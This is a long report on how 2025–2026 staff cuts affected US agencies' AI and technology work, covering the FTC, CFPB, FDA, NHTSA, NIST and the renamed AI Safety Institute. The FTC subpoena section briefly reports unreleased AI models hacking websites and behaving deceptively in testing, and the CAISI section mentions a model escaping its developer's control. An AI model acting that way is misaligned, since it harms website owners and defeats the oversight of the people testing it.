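On April 3, 2025, seven weeks after the GSA dismissals, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memos on how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22). Bennett writes that the administration "directed" every agency to find and hire more people with AI experience. But M-25-21, in a copy that the ACLU (2025) published after a records request, only "strongly encouraged" agencies to prioritize hiring, training and keeping technical staff for AI work, and its section on staff sets no hiring target or deadline. Trump's February order had called for strict limits on hiring.

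The memo's requirements are much firmer for the work such staff would do. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also assess the system's likely effects and, within a year, either document that they meet the minimum standards or stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing. If the agency cannot see a vendor's model or code, it has to test the system from outside, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers. Designing such a test takes skills the surge had been recruiting for.

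The administration has not directly explained why it let AI staff go while encouraging agencies to hire more of them. The White House and OMB did not respond to Bennett. In a White House (2025) announcement of the memos, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official who had warned of a shortage of AI talent in government, said the memos would remove needless restrictions. Neither mentioned the dismissals. GSA said it was helping to "right size the federal workforce", and Homeland Security said it was eliminating waste and incompetence.

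*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper by the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, makes a fuller case from the administration's side. It blames the shortage of AI staff on slow hiring and low pay. Most federal salaries cannot exceed $195,200, while the institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. The paper also argues that strong job protections make managers reluctant to hire. These obstacles are real, and Biden's task force had complained about pay too, but they do not explain why agencies dismissed people who had already accepted a government salary and had weak job protections.

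A better defense is that the administration wanted different people. M-25-21 tells agencies to look for candidates who have designed, deployed and scaled AI systems, while the surge had also hired lawyers, policy writers and recent graduates. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) considers a related argument, that removing more cautious staff would speed up AI progress. Frazier, writing about planned cuts at NIST, replies that technical staff carry out policies that others set. That reply is more convincing for engineers than for the recruits who had helped write Biden's policy on federal AI use, which the April memos revised. Even so, GSA does not seem to have chosen whom to dismiss by skill. It dismissed senior Innovation Fellows along with beginners and did not ask their supervisors.

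Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the National AI Initiative Office in the Biden White House, predicted that the dismissals would make people "think twice" about government work. They do not seem to have deterred large numbers of early-career applicants. OPM announced a recruitment program called Tech Force in December 2025, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. Experienced specialists with secure private-sector jobs may be harder to win back. By August 2026, OPM wanted at least 33 percent of agencies' outside hires to be early in their careers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026). The Digital Corps fellows GSA had moved to dismiss 18 months earlier would have counted toward that target.

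## Case records from consumer protection and product safety agencies

The recruits of the AI talent surge worked on scattered projects whose results agencies rarely published. Regulators' work is better documented because they open cases, issue orders and approve products, with help from small groups of technologists. But a regulator can do less because its leaders want it to, as well as because it has lost staff. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the policy change and the dismissals came within a week of each other.

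### What technologists do in an investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its technologists work directly with attorneys on consumer protection and competition cases, according to the agency's account of its technology work from 2021 to January 2025. Stephanie Nguyen, then its chief technology officer, gave "dissecting claims made about an AI-powered product" as an example of their work (The Washington Times, 2023).

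An FTC case often begins with a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena the agency can send before filing a lawsuit. A lawyer might ask for all documents about a product's accuracy, and the company could answer with thousands of emails and sales slides. A technologist would know to ask for the test data, the results for each version of the product, and records of which version customers were using at the time.

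The next job is reading code and logs, which can reveal problems that a privacy policy does not. Suppose a company promises to delete voice recordings after 30 days. Its code may include a deletion routine, but its logs may show that the routine failed for months or never reached the backup copies.

Sometimes the agency needs a test of the product itself. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate, while independent testing found it to be 53 percent accurate, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. If half the test passages were written by people and half by AI, guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The result depends heavily on the choice of passages, because a detector may do well on student essays and badly on product reviews. Outside testers can run such a test, but someone at the agency has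 to judge whether it was fair before lawyers rely on it in court.

The last step is checking that the remedy works. The FTC's order bars Workado from making misleading claims about how well its products perform. The surest way to check a new accuracy claim is to test the new version of the product. Orders to delete data are harder to check, because copies may survive in backups or in models trained on the data. In fiscal 2025 the FTC reviewed compliance with its orders in over 360 matters involving about 1,700 defendants.

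### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees banks, lenders and payment apps. Elon Musk posted "CFPB RIP" on February 7, 2025. The next day Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, ordered a halt to all work and turned down the Federal Reserve's funding for the following quarter, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*.

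The following Thursday the bureau dismissed around 20 technologists from a team that specialized in large technology companies' move into financial products, three people told Verge reporter Feiner. The dismissal email went to everyone on a temporary or term appointment and cited Trump's February 11 order on layoffs, according to American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB*. Former director Rohit Chopra had hired most of them. Some lost access to their computers within minutes, and others were locked out before they knew they had been dismissed. As at other agencies, the type of appointment decided who left. The bureau has not published the team's size before or after the dismissals, so the share dismissed cannot be calculated.

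The order of events suggests policy, more than a shortage of engineers, stopped the bureau's enforcement. Vought halted all work five days before the technologists were dismissed. Around the end of February, the bureau dropped seven enforcement cases within a week, including one against the credit reporting company TransUnion. It had already investigated and filed those cases, so it did not need more technologists to decide whether to continue. The dismissals matter more for cases the bureau might want to open later, particularly against technology companies.

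The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the bureau's staff, joined consumer and civil rights groups in suing Vought and the bureau on February 9. The union argued that the administration was closing an agency that only Congress can abolish. An employee testifying under the pseudonym Alex Doe described a plan to dismiss probationary and term staff first, then entire offices totaling about 1,200 people, and then most of the remaining staff within 60 to 90 days.

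The bureau answered that important operations were intact, but its staff contradicted it. The union's *Plaintiffs Motion for Leave to File Supplemental Declarations* summarizes their statements. Adam Scott, the director of digital services, said that Vought had decided to delete the bureau's homepage, that this "was not an error", and that staff were refused permission to repair it. Matthew Pfaff, chief of staff of the office that handles consumer complaints, disputed the bureau's claim that work on its complaint database was continuing. The union chose these witnesses, but they ran the systems they described and risked their jobs by speaking.

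Erie Meyer, the bureau's chief technologist until February 7, warned in the *Second Declaration of Erie Meyer* that twelve years of records could be "irretrievably lost" unless the court acted. She also said the bureau had canceled 32 cybersecurity contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Former CFPB Chief Technologist Tells Court Agency Cuts Put Data at Risk*. Her statement is good evidence of what records the bureau held and how they could be damaged, but it doesn't show that any were lost, and she left before most of the cuts.

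In March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a preliminary injunction that barred the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismantling itself and required it to reinstate the probationary and term employees it had dismissed. An appeals panel overturned the injunction in August, but in December the full District of Columbia Circuit set that decision aside and agreed to rehear the case. Reinstatement would have covered the bureau's technologists, but would not by itself have given them cases to work on.

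### The Federal Trade Commission

When the FTC announced its Office of Technology in February 2023, it planned to roughly double its in-house technologists by hiring about 12 people, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. That implies a total of about two dozen. The agency wanted security engineers, data scientists and AI experts.

In February 2025 Jake Denton, a technology policy researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation, replaced Nguyen as the FTC's chief technology officer, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). Soon afterward the FTC dismissed around a dozen people from four units, including the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025). Since the other three units each lost at least one person, the Office of Technology lost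 at most about nine people that day, and probably fewer.

The FTC's Office of Technology still exists, but its size is not public. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) lists Ian Mason as its acting head in December 2025, and the FTC's *Bureau Directors* page still listed him as acting chief technology officer in 2026. The agency's budget request has no separate line for the office. In Senate testimony, the FTC (2026) named four components that carry out its work and did not include the office. That may only reflect the office's supporting role, since the budget request lists it among the offices that assist the main bureaus.

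About 250 people left the FTC as a whole in fiscal 2025, nearly twice the usual number, after the agency offered them payments to leave, according to acting inspector general Gould (2026) in *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges*. The FTC counted 1,292 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2024 and 1,225 in fiscal 2025, and expected 1,183 for 2026. The fiscal 2025 drop is smaller than the number of departures because the measure counts hours worked over the year, so someone who left in June still counts as most of a position.

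The losses were uneven. The FTC division that enforces privacy law lost only four of its 48 full-time employees between mid-January and late August 2025, according to *FTC's privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts* (Hughes, 2025). The FTC began advertising jobs again that September, and by February 2026 it was bringing in 15 attorneys, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians, the three roles it had advertised. The statisticians could help judge a product test, but the list includes no software engineers or security specialists.

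Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told a House panel in 2025 that "we can accomplish the mission with 1,100 employees", as Godoy reported for Reuters. That would have been the agency's smallest staff in ten years. A year later he asked for 1,183 positions and nearly $45 million more than Congress had provided for 2026, and he told MLex (2026) that he needed antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. He did not mention technologists in that account.

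Ferguson also changed policy. By March 2025 the FTC had removed around 300 posts about AI, consumer protection and its lawsuits against technology companies, and it later removed others about AI risks and open-source models, according to TechCrunch's *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*. The removals did not change the law, but they left companies with less explanation of how the agency interprets it. A shortage of engineers would not explain these removals. In April 2026 Ferguson told Congress that the FTC should not be an "all-purpose AI regulator" but would pursue deceptive claims about AI and fraud that uses it (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

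The FTC continued to bring cases in fiscal 2025, filing 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court and nine administrative ones, including some over false claims about AI products. The fiscal year began in October 2024, so these totals include almost four months of the Biden administration. They also give equal weight to a simple billing case and one that depends on how an algorithm works, so they are a poor measure of what the departed technologists had contributed.

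### Reviewers of AI medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices, including software that reads scans, can go on sale. It dismissed more than 1,000 people over the Presidents Day weekend in February 2025, according to Reuters, cited by MedTech Dive. NBC News' sources said the FDA's device center lost 180 people, while Scott Whitaker, head of the device makers' trade group AdvaMed, had heard 230 to 240. Former employees said 220 of those dismissed worked on device safety and put the total for the whole FDA at only about 700, according to SC Media.

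The cuts fell heavily on AI staff because the FDA had been hiring in that field, and recent hires were on probation. Whitaker said that fees from device makers paid at least part of many of these salaries, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals. Dismissing those reviewers therefore saved taxpayers less than the reviewers' total pay, and companies risked slower decisions on products they had paid the agency to review.

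Within about a week, the FDA began reversing the dismissals. One reviewer received an email saying the dismissal was "officially rescinded effective immediately", RAPS reported, and a source in the same report thought the agency had recalled many or most of the device reviewers. The FDA took back two of the three people dismissed from its digital health office, along with reviewers of AI imaging software, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*. MSSP Alert reported that The New York Times had counted about a dozen returning staff who worked on approvals of AI medical software. Reuters said the FDA planned to rehire around 300 people in all.

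MSSP Alert reported no such reversals at the US Digital Service or at CISA. The FDA's reviewers had the support of an organized industry that needed their decisions, which probably helped bring about their recall. Fortune (2025) reported that Steve Silverman, a former FDA device official, called the dismissals "counterproductive" but welcomed the recall.

The FDA continued to lose staff after the recall, laying off about 3,500 people in April. The Department of Health and Human Services had said those layoffs would spare device reviewers, but by July the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) was describing a steady stream of departures from the device center. The center's total losses were still unknown. GAO found that the whole FDA shrank by 21 percent during 2025, from 21,026 to 16,602 employees. GAO recorded only 672 departures of probationary staff that year, fewer than Reuters counted for one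 weekend. Either the FDA canceled a large share of the dismissals or the early estimates were too high.

Review times would be the most direct measure of harm. Just after the recall, MedTech Dive reported that it was unclear whether companies would wait longer, since some reviewers had already handed in their laptops and badges. Longer waits could also come from more applications or from products that are harder to review, and a thinly staffed office might still meet its deadlines by asking fewer questions.

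### The highway safety agency's automated-driving staff

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates crashes and sets vehicle safety standards. During the Biden administration, it grew from about 600 employees to about 800 and formed a team of about seven to oversee automated vehicles, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. The February 2025 cuts removed 4 percent of the agency's staff but three of the specialists on that team, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Alfaro's *Elon Musk Fired Self-Drive Car Safety Experts*.

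Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposed the cuts, later said that the highway safety agency's automation office had at one point been down to four people, which matches the press reports. In the same statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, she said the agency as a whole had lost 25 percent of its staff. GAO's figures do not show the agency separately, but they make her number plausible. Without the Federal Aviation Administration, the Transportation Department shrank by 21 percent in 2025, from 11,001 to 8,656 employees. A 25 percent loss would return the highway safety agency to about its size before Biden took office, with more automated vehicles to oversee.

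The agency had eight open investigations into Tesla at the time, and Tesla's chief executive was leading the cost-cutting effort. Condon (2025), in *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency*, pointed out this conflict of interest. The conflict is real, but it does not prove that anyone singled out the team, because several members were new to government and a rule that selected probationary staff would have included them anyway. One of the dismissed engineers told The Washington Post that the number of federal staff able to understand the safety case for Tesla's vehicles was now "almost nonexistent".

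The loss may also have hindered the administration's own plans. The agency wants to revise its standards for gear controls, windshield wipers, defrosters and lights, which assume a human driver, according to Foley & Lardner, a law firm that advises manufacturers. Writing looser standards takes engineers who understand automated driving. According to Alfaro, the seven specialists had been writing the rules for vehicles such as Tesla's Cybercab, so losing three of them could delay the approvals Tesla wants.

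### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, after several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The inquiry had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

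On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and had warned them that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It also said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

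The FTC still opened a large AI case with a smaller staff once its leaders wanted one. Lawyers can do much of the early work, such as comparing a company's marketing with what its employees wrote privately, but other questions need technical judgment. If one company reports five incidents and another reports fifty, the second may have more dangerous models, or it may monitor them better. Investigators would have to read the monitoring code and sample the logs to find out which. Investigators also can't buy an unreleased model and test it, as a tester could with Workado's detector.

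The FTC staff most likely to do this are the technologists under Mason, the new statisticians, and whoever fills the 38 positions budgeted for "litigation technology and analysis". None of these groups is known to include anyone who has tested an advanced AI model. The FTC declined to tell CBS News anything more about the inquiry.

The FTC will also have to protect the documents the companies send, since those about safeguards could help an attacker. Gould reported that the office running the FTC's systems lost its deputy chief information officer and deputy chief information security officer in 2025. The office replied that it had kept operations stable by redistributing work and cross-training staff. Mark Gray, who was both chief information officer and chief AI officer, left in 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *FTC CIO Mark Gray Departs After 6 Years*.

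Better engineers would strengthen the evidence but would not shorten the legal process for getting refunds. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC can't go straight to court for refunds over deceptive conduct that breaks no specific rule. Gould explains that the agency must first win a case in its own administrative process and then sue, which is slow and expensive.

The FTC can hire outside experts, but Gould lists their cost as a continuing problem, and case teams have to justify using them when no in-house expert is available. It could also borrow staff from the Commerce Department's AI testing office. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would be another obvious source of advice, but the FTC is investigating it too, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

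## Budgets and published standards: NIST

When the FTC challenges a company's claim about accuracy, both sides need an accepted way to measure it. NIST develops many such methods, but it cannot regulate AI companies, so its influence depends on others choosing to use its work.

### How voluntary standards gain force

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework asks an organization to assign responsibility for AI risks, identify the risks of each system, measure them and act on the results. No federal law requires companies to follow it, but customers can write it into contracts and legislators can refer to it in laws. The AI law that Texas passed in 2025, for example, offers a defense to some companies that follow the latest version of NIST's generative AI guide or a similar framework. NIST can therefore change a company's legal position in Texas by revising the guide, without a vote by the state's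 legislators.

Measuring the risks is the hardest part. Suppose two vendors each report that their hiring software makes mistakes in 2 percent of cases. One counts only rejections of qualified applicants, and the other counts every wrong decision. A buyer can't compare the products until someone defines a mistake, chooses the test data and works out how much the result could vary by chance. This work requires statisticians and computer scientists who have run such tests.

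NIST staff also sit on international standards committees, alongside engineers from companies and other governments. The people who attend write the text of the standard, and a committee will finish it even if no American measurement scientist is there. NIST's Standards Coordination Office, which helps federal agencies coordinate on standards, had only an acting director in June 2025 (Burkhardt 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

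### From 497 expected dismissals to 73

Axios' *Scoop* reported in February 2025 that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. It expected the staff carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories and research, to lose 57 percent of those working on incentives for manufacturers and 67 percent of those working on research. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST could dismiss up to roughly 500 people. Some employees had already received verbal notice, but some of Bloomberg's sources said officials had not made a final decision.

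On March 3 the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about a seventh of the number expected. Axios (2025) reports that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same totals but reports that NIST had hired the 42 under a provision for "scientific, engineering, and professional personnel". Both accounts could be right, because "professional" can cover people who assess a company's finances or manage its grant.

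One dismissed employee said two-thirds of the CHIPS for America staff had gone. If those 42 people were two-thirds of the staff, the whole program would have had only 63 employees. The fraction matches the forecast for the research staff, so the employee may have meant only that group.

The reports do not explain why the number fell so far. Judge Alsup had issued his first order against OPM a few days earlier, and Democrats on the House Science Committee had written to the Commerce Department about the plan, according to AIP (2025). Either could have made officials more careful, or the department may have exempted more people after reviewing the list. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) reported that technology trade groups, including TechNet, raised concerns only after the dismissals.

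### More than 700 departures in a year

NIST lost far more people over the rest of the year. APS News' *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026) used OPM data to count more than 700 departures in 2025, and found that the agency shrank by 15 percent. None left through a reduction in force, and only about 80 took deferred resignation, or about 11 percent of departures, compared with 63 percent at NASA. Even if none of the 73 dismissed employees came back, about 550 people must have left in other ways, mostly by ordinary resignation or retirement.

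The timing of losses across the Commerce Department fits this pattern. According to GAO, about four-fifths of the department's fall in headcount had happened by late June 2025, compared with about a quarter across all 22 reporting agencies. Most deferred resignations took effect later, so the early fall suggests that people left outright. The department as a whole shrank by 14.7 percent, almost the same as NIST, so these figures give no sign that the department singled NIST out.

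The losses were heavier in the Information Technology Laboratory, the part of NIST that matters most for AI. The laboratory wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, develops federal encryption standards and runs the national database of software flaws. It lost about 89 people and had 289 left in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). That is nearly a quarter of its staff, assuming it hired almost nobody in the meantime.

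David Cooper, a specialist in the laboratory's Computer Security Division, is one of the people who left. In December 2025, *Considerations for Achieving Cryptographic Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) listed Cooper as a NIST author. By October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) listed Cooper as one of its five authors and as a former employee. The report doesn't say when or why Cooper left, so this may have been a normal retirement or a move to another job. The departure still left NIST with one fewer experienced cryptographer during the government's largest change of encryption in decades.

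In June 2025, acting officials also held four of NIST's senior posts: director, chief financial officer, chief counsel and head of the Communications Technology Laboratory. New administrations often leave such posts open for months, so these vacancies are weak evidence of damage from the cuts. The Computer Security Division still had an acting chief in May 2026, according to its annual report (NIST (2026)), but the director's post had been filled by October 2026.

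### Budgets requested and approved

The White House's budget outline for fiscal 2026 proposed cutting NIST by $325 million. The spending package Congress was considering in early 2026 would have cut much less, taking $13 million from NIST's laboratory programs, which receive about $1 billion a year. Kevin Stine, who directs the Information Technology Laboratory, called the package's figures "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen.

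A budget cut of roughly 1 percent cannot explain why the laboratory lost nearly a quarter of its staff. The administration's offers, dismissals and hiring freeze had already reduced the staff, and NIST cannot use money from Congress to replace the people who left if it cannot hire. It could spend some of the money on contractors or equipment, but a contractor would need time to learn why NIST had chosen one test method over another.

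Stine did not ask for more money or staff. He said the constraints were forcing "a very focused discussion on prioritization", with emerging technologies and the administration's priorities coming first. AI and encryption probably qualify, so the cuts may have done more harm to the laboratory's less prominent work.

### AI guidance before and after the cuts

In July 2024 NIST published the guide to generative AI required by Biden's order. Its AI work continued after the cuts. In September 2025 NIST presented a project to adapt its general catalog of security controls to AI systems. The adapted versions, called overlays, are meant to cover problems such as tampering with a model, training data of unknown origin and inputs designed to fool the system. An agency that already uses the catalog could add these controls without starting a separate process for AI.

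In 2026 NIST asked for public comments on using AI to analyze and report on an organization's cybersecurity. This work is useful to security managers, but it does not help anyone measure whether an AI system is safe.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework, and presented this as protecting free speech. It also called on NIST to publish guidance to help agencies evaluate AI systems themselves. An editor could make the deletions in a few days, but the guidance would need people who know how tests go wrong. If NIST made only the deletions, it could report a revised framework without having improved anyone's ability to test AI. NIST's model-testing office shares some of this work.

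A count of publications would not show that difference, because a light revision counts the same as a new test method. Counts also lag behind changes in staff. The post-quantum report appeared in October 2026 with Cooper's name on it, but Cooper did all of that work before leaving. NIST's annual cybersecurity report, published in May 2026, covers fiscal 2025, which began before any of the cuts.

Author lists can also be misleading. The paper by Barker and colleagues has seven NIST authors and four from outside, but readers cannot tell from the list who did the difficult parts. NIST might publish more for a year or two after losing experts, if the remaining staff finish old drafts and start fewer long experiments.

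### The vulnerability database

The National Vulnerability Database is a public catalog of software flaws. Other organizations report and number the flaws, and NIST's analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products. Many security tools use these details to identify which of a company's systems to fix first, so an entry without them is much less useful.

The backlog of unfinished entries predates the 2025 cuts. NIST sharply slowed its analysis in early 2024, and the number of newly reported flaws rose by about a third that year. NIST later returned to its earlier pace, but by then this was too slow to stop the backlog growing. AI then helped find far more flaws in 2026.

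A bigger backlog is poor evidence of the staff cuts' effect, because more reports were coming in and it would have grown even with the same number of analysts. A fairer measure would be how many entries each analyst completed and how often those entries contained mistakes, before and after the cuts.

### Checking encryption products

NIST's output is easier to measure in its encryption work. Federal agencies need to know that the encryption in the products they buy meets government standards, so an independent laboratory tests each product and NIST reviews the results with its Canadian counterpart. Until recently, staff did this by reading hundreds of pages of technical documents, often in formats they could not search.

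The 30 most recent reviews as of early 2026 averaged 348 days. The backlog had still fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, so NIST could improve the service while losing staff. David Hawes, who manages the program, said the progress came "in spite of the loss" and that the queue would be much shorter if those people had stayed. Hawes had a reason to defend the value of the staff, but his claim is plausible because so much of the work was manual.

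NIST hopes that automation will eventually reduce the time it takes to review encryption products to days. Junior employees used to do much of the reading, so software could replace some of their work. But new staff also learned to recognize flawed products by doing that reading, so an agency that automates it will need another way to train them.

The queue matters more now because agencies are replacing older encryption with post-quantum methods, designed to resist attack by future quantum computers. NIST plans to phase out older methods such as RSA by 2030. It had tested its first post-quantum product by early 2026, but an agency that waits a year for each approval will struggle to switch quickly.

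### Anthropic's lattice results

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an unreleased Claude model on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) explains in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of the papers strengthen the case for lattice encryption. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key and protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare. ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

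A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain points are easy to find with the secret key and extremely hard to find without it. NIST's standards use lattices built from repeating blocks, which makes the encryption faster but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

The amount of computation the new attack needs depends on the size of each block and the number of blocks. As the blocks get bigger, that amount grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But NIST's standards keep the block size fixed at 256 and add more blocks for stronger security, so the attack's main advantage does not apply to them directly. Even against the weakest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Researchers already know attacks that need much less computation, and those are impractical too.

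This analysis comes from the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies. CIRG lists none of them as affiliated with NIST. The panel published its assessment on the same day as Anthropic's papers and included a formula for the attack's running time and an estimate of its cost, which it calculated with help from AI models.

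NIST responded on December 3 that it had "assessed the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards (NIST (2026)). This agrees with the panel's conclusion but does not show how much of the analysis NIST did itself. Its cryptographers may have worked through the attack or checked the panel's reasoning.

NIST's staff could have had time for a full analysis. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers on November 16. If the government passed them to NIST that day, its staff had 17 days. NIST also still employed at least four of the people who wrote its October report on the move to post-quantum encryption. It therefore had people who could judge the panel's argument, which is easier than being the first to make it.

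Relying on outsiders would not in itself show that NIST had declined. NIST chose its post-quantum standards through an open competition in which cryptographers around the world submitted designs and attacked one another's. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a member of the panel, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. But NIST's own experts still had to compare the designs, decide which attacks were serious and choose how much safety margin to require. The fairest comparison would be with how NIST handled an attack of similar difficulty before 2025.

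The government also had expertise outside NIST. The National Security Agency (NSA), for example, has its own cryptographers. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that those weaknesses were unrelated to its lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

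The follow-up work will take more effort from NIST than its December statement did. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack and wants NIST to prioritize standards based on a wider range of mathematics. NIST had already chosen one backup, HQC, that does not depend on lattices. NIST's first post-quantum competition took almost eight years from the call for designs to the finished standards, and another would need cryptographers who could stay for most of it.

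## Budget, leadership and mandate: from the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The NIST office that tests advanced AI models began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The office kept most of its testing duties through both changes, but its leadership was much less stable and its budget stayed small.

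### The June 2025 mandate

No statute created AISI, so its original mandate is best understood from its early work and its leaders' statements. In March 2024 its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said the institute would reduce the risks of AI models and work on watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. It also worked with allied governments. *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* reports that AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine new models and suggest improvements before release. In early 2025 it released draft guidelines on managing risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons.

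On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the renamed office six duties (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

| Duty in the June 2025 statement | Compared with AISI |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving AI security, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Kept, but for "security" and not "safety" |
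| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Assess American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign AI, and international competition | Added |
| Look for backdoors, security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Added |
| Develop and run tests with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
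| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensure American "dominance" of AI standards | Changed from developing common practices with allies |

The statement drops watermarking and uses the word "safety" only in the office's old name. The phrase "demonstrable risks" may also have narrowed the office's work. A tester can demonstrate that a model writes working malware, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model might escape its developer's control. The office still worked on some newer problems, and by late 2026 it had published practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test their models.

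Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had limited innovators "under the guise of national security". AISI had no power to regulate, and companies worked with it voluntarily before and after the change.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's reading fits the office's testing duties, while Carvao's fits its new role abroad, which was to argue against other governments' rules. But some of the old international cooperation continued. The network that the office founded in November 2024 still has ten members, including Britain, Japan and the European Union, according to NIST's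 *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The network's name now refers to measurement, evaluation and science and does not mention safety.

The July 2025 AI Action Plan gave the office much more to do. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 recruitment page, counts seventeen assignments, covering security research, national security tests, global competition, measurement science, coordination between agencies and voluntary standards. Some go well beyond Lutnick's list. For example, NIST and CAISI were to work with industry to bring AI into the standards and procedures for responding to computer incidents (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). According to NIST, the plan also charged it with leading "the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models". Because the assignments are recommendations,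 a short-staffed office can postpone them more easily.

In a March presentation, NIST (2026) gave the office five focus areas. Two were about spreading American AI, at home and abroad. The other three were about competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries.

The duties changed very little under the third name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six duties as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and refers to "NIST staff" where Lutnick's statement had named the Information Technology Laboratory.

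### Staff and recruitment

Kelly left in February 2025, four months before the first renaming. Others left around the same time, but there is no public count of them. NIST's dismissals that March reportedly spared technical staff, so they probably removed few, if any, of AISI's researchers.

Some of the office's most experienced people stayed. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that Paul Christiano was still the office's head of AI safety. Christiano had earlier led work at OpenAI on making language models behave as their developers intend. The article also reports that people in the field widely regarded the office's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

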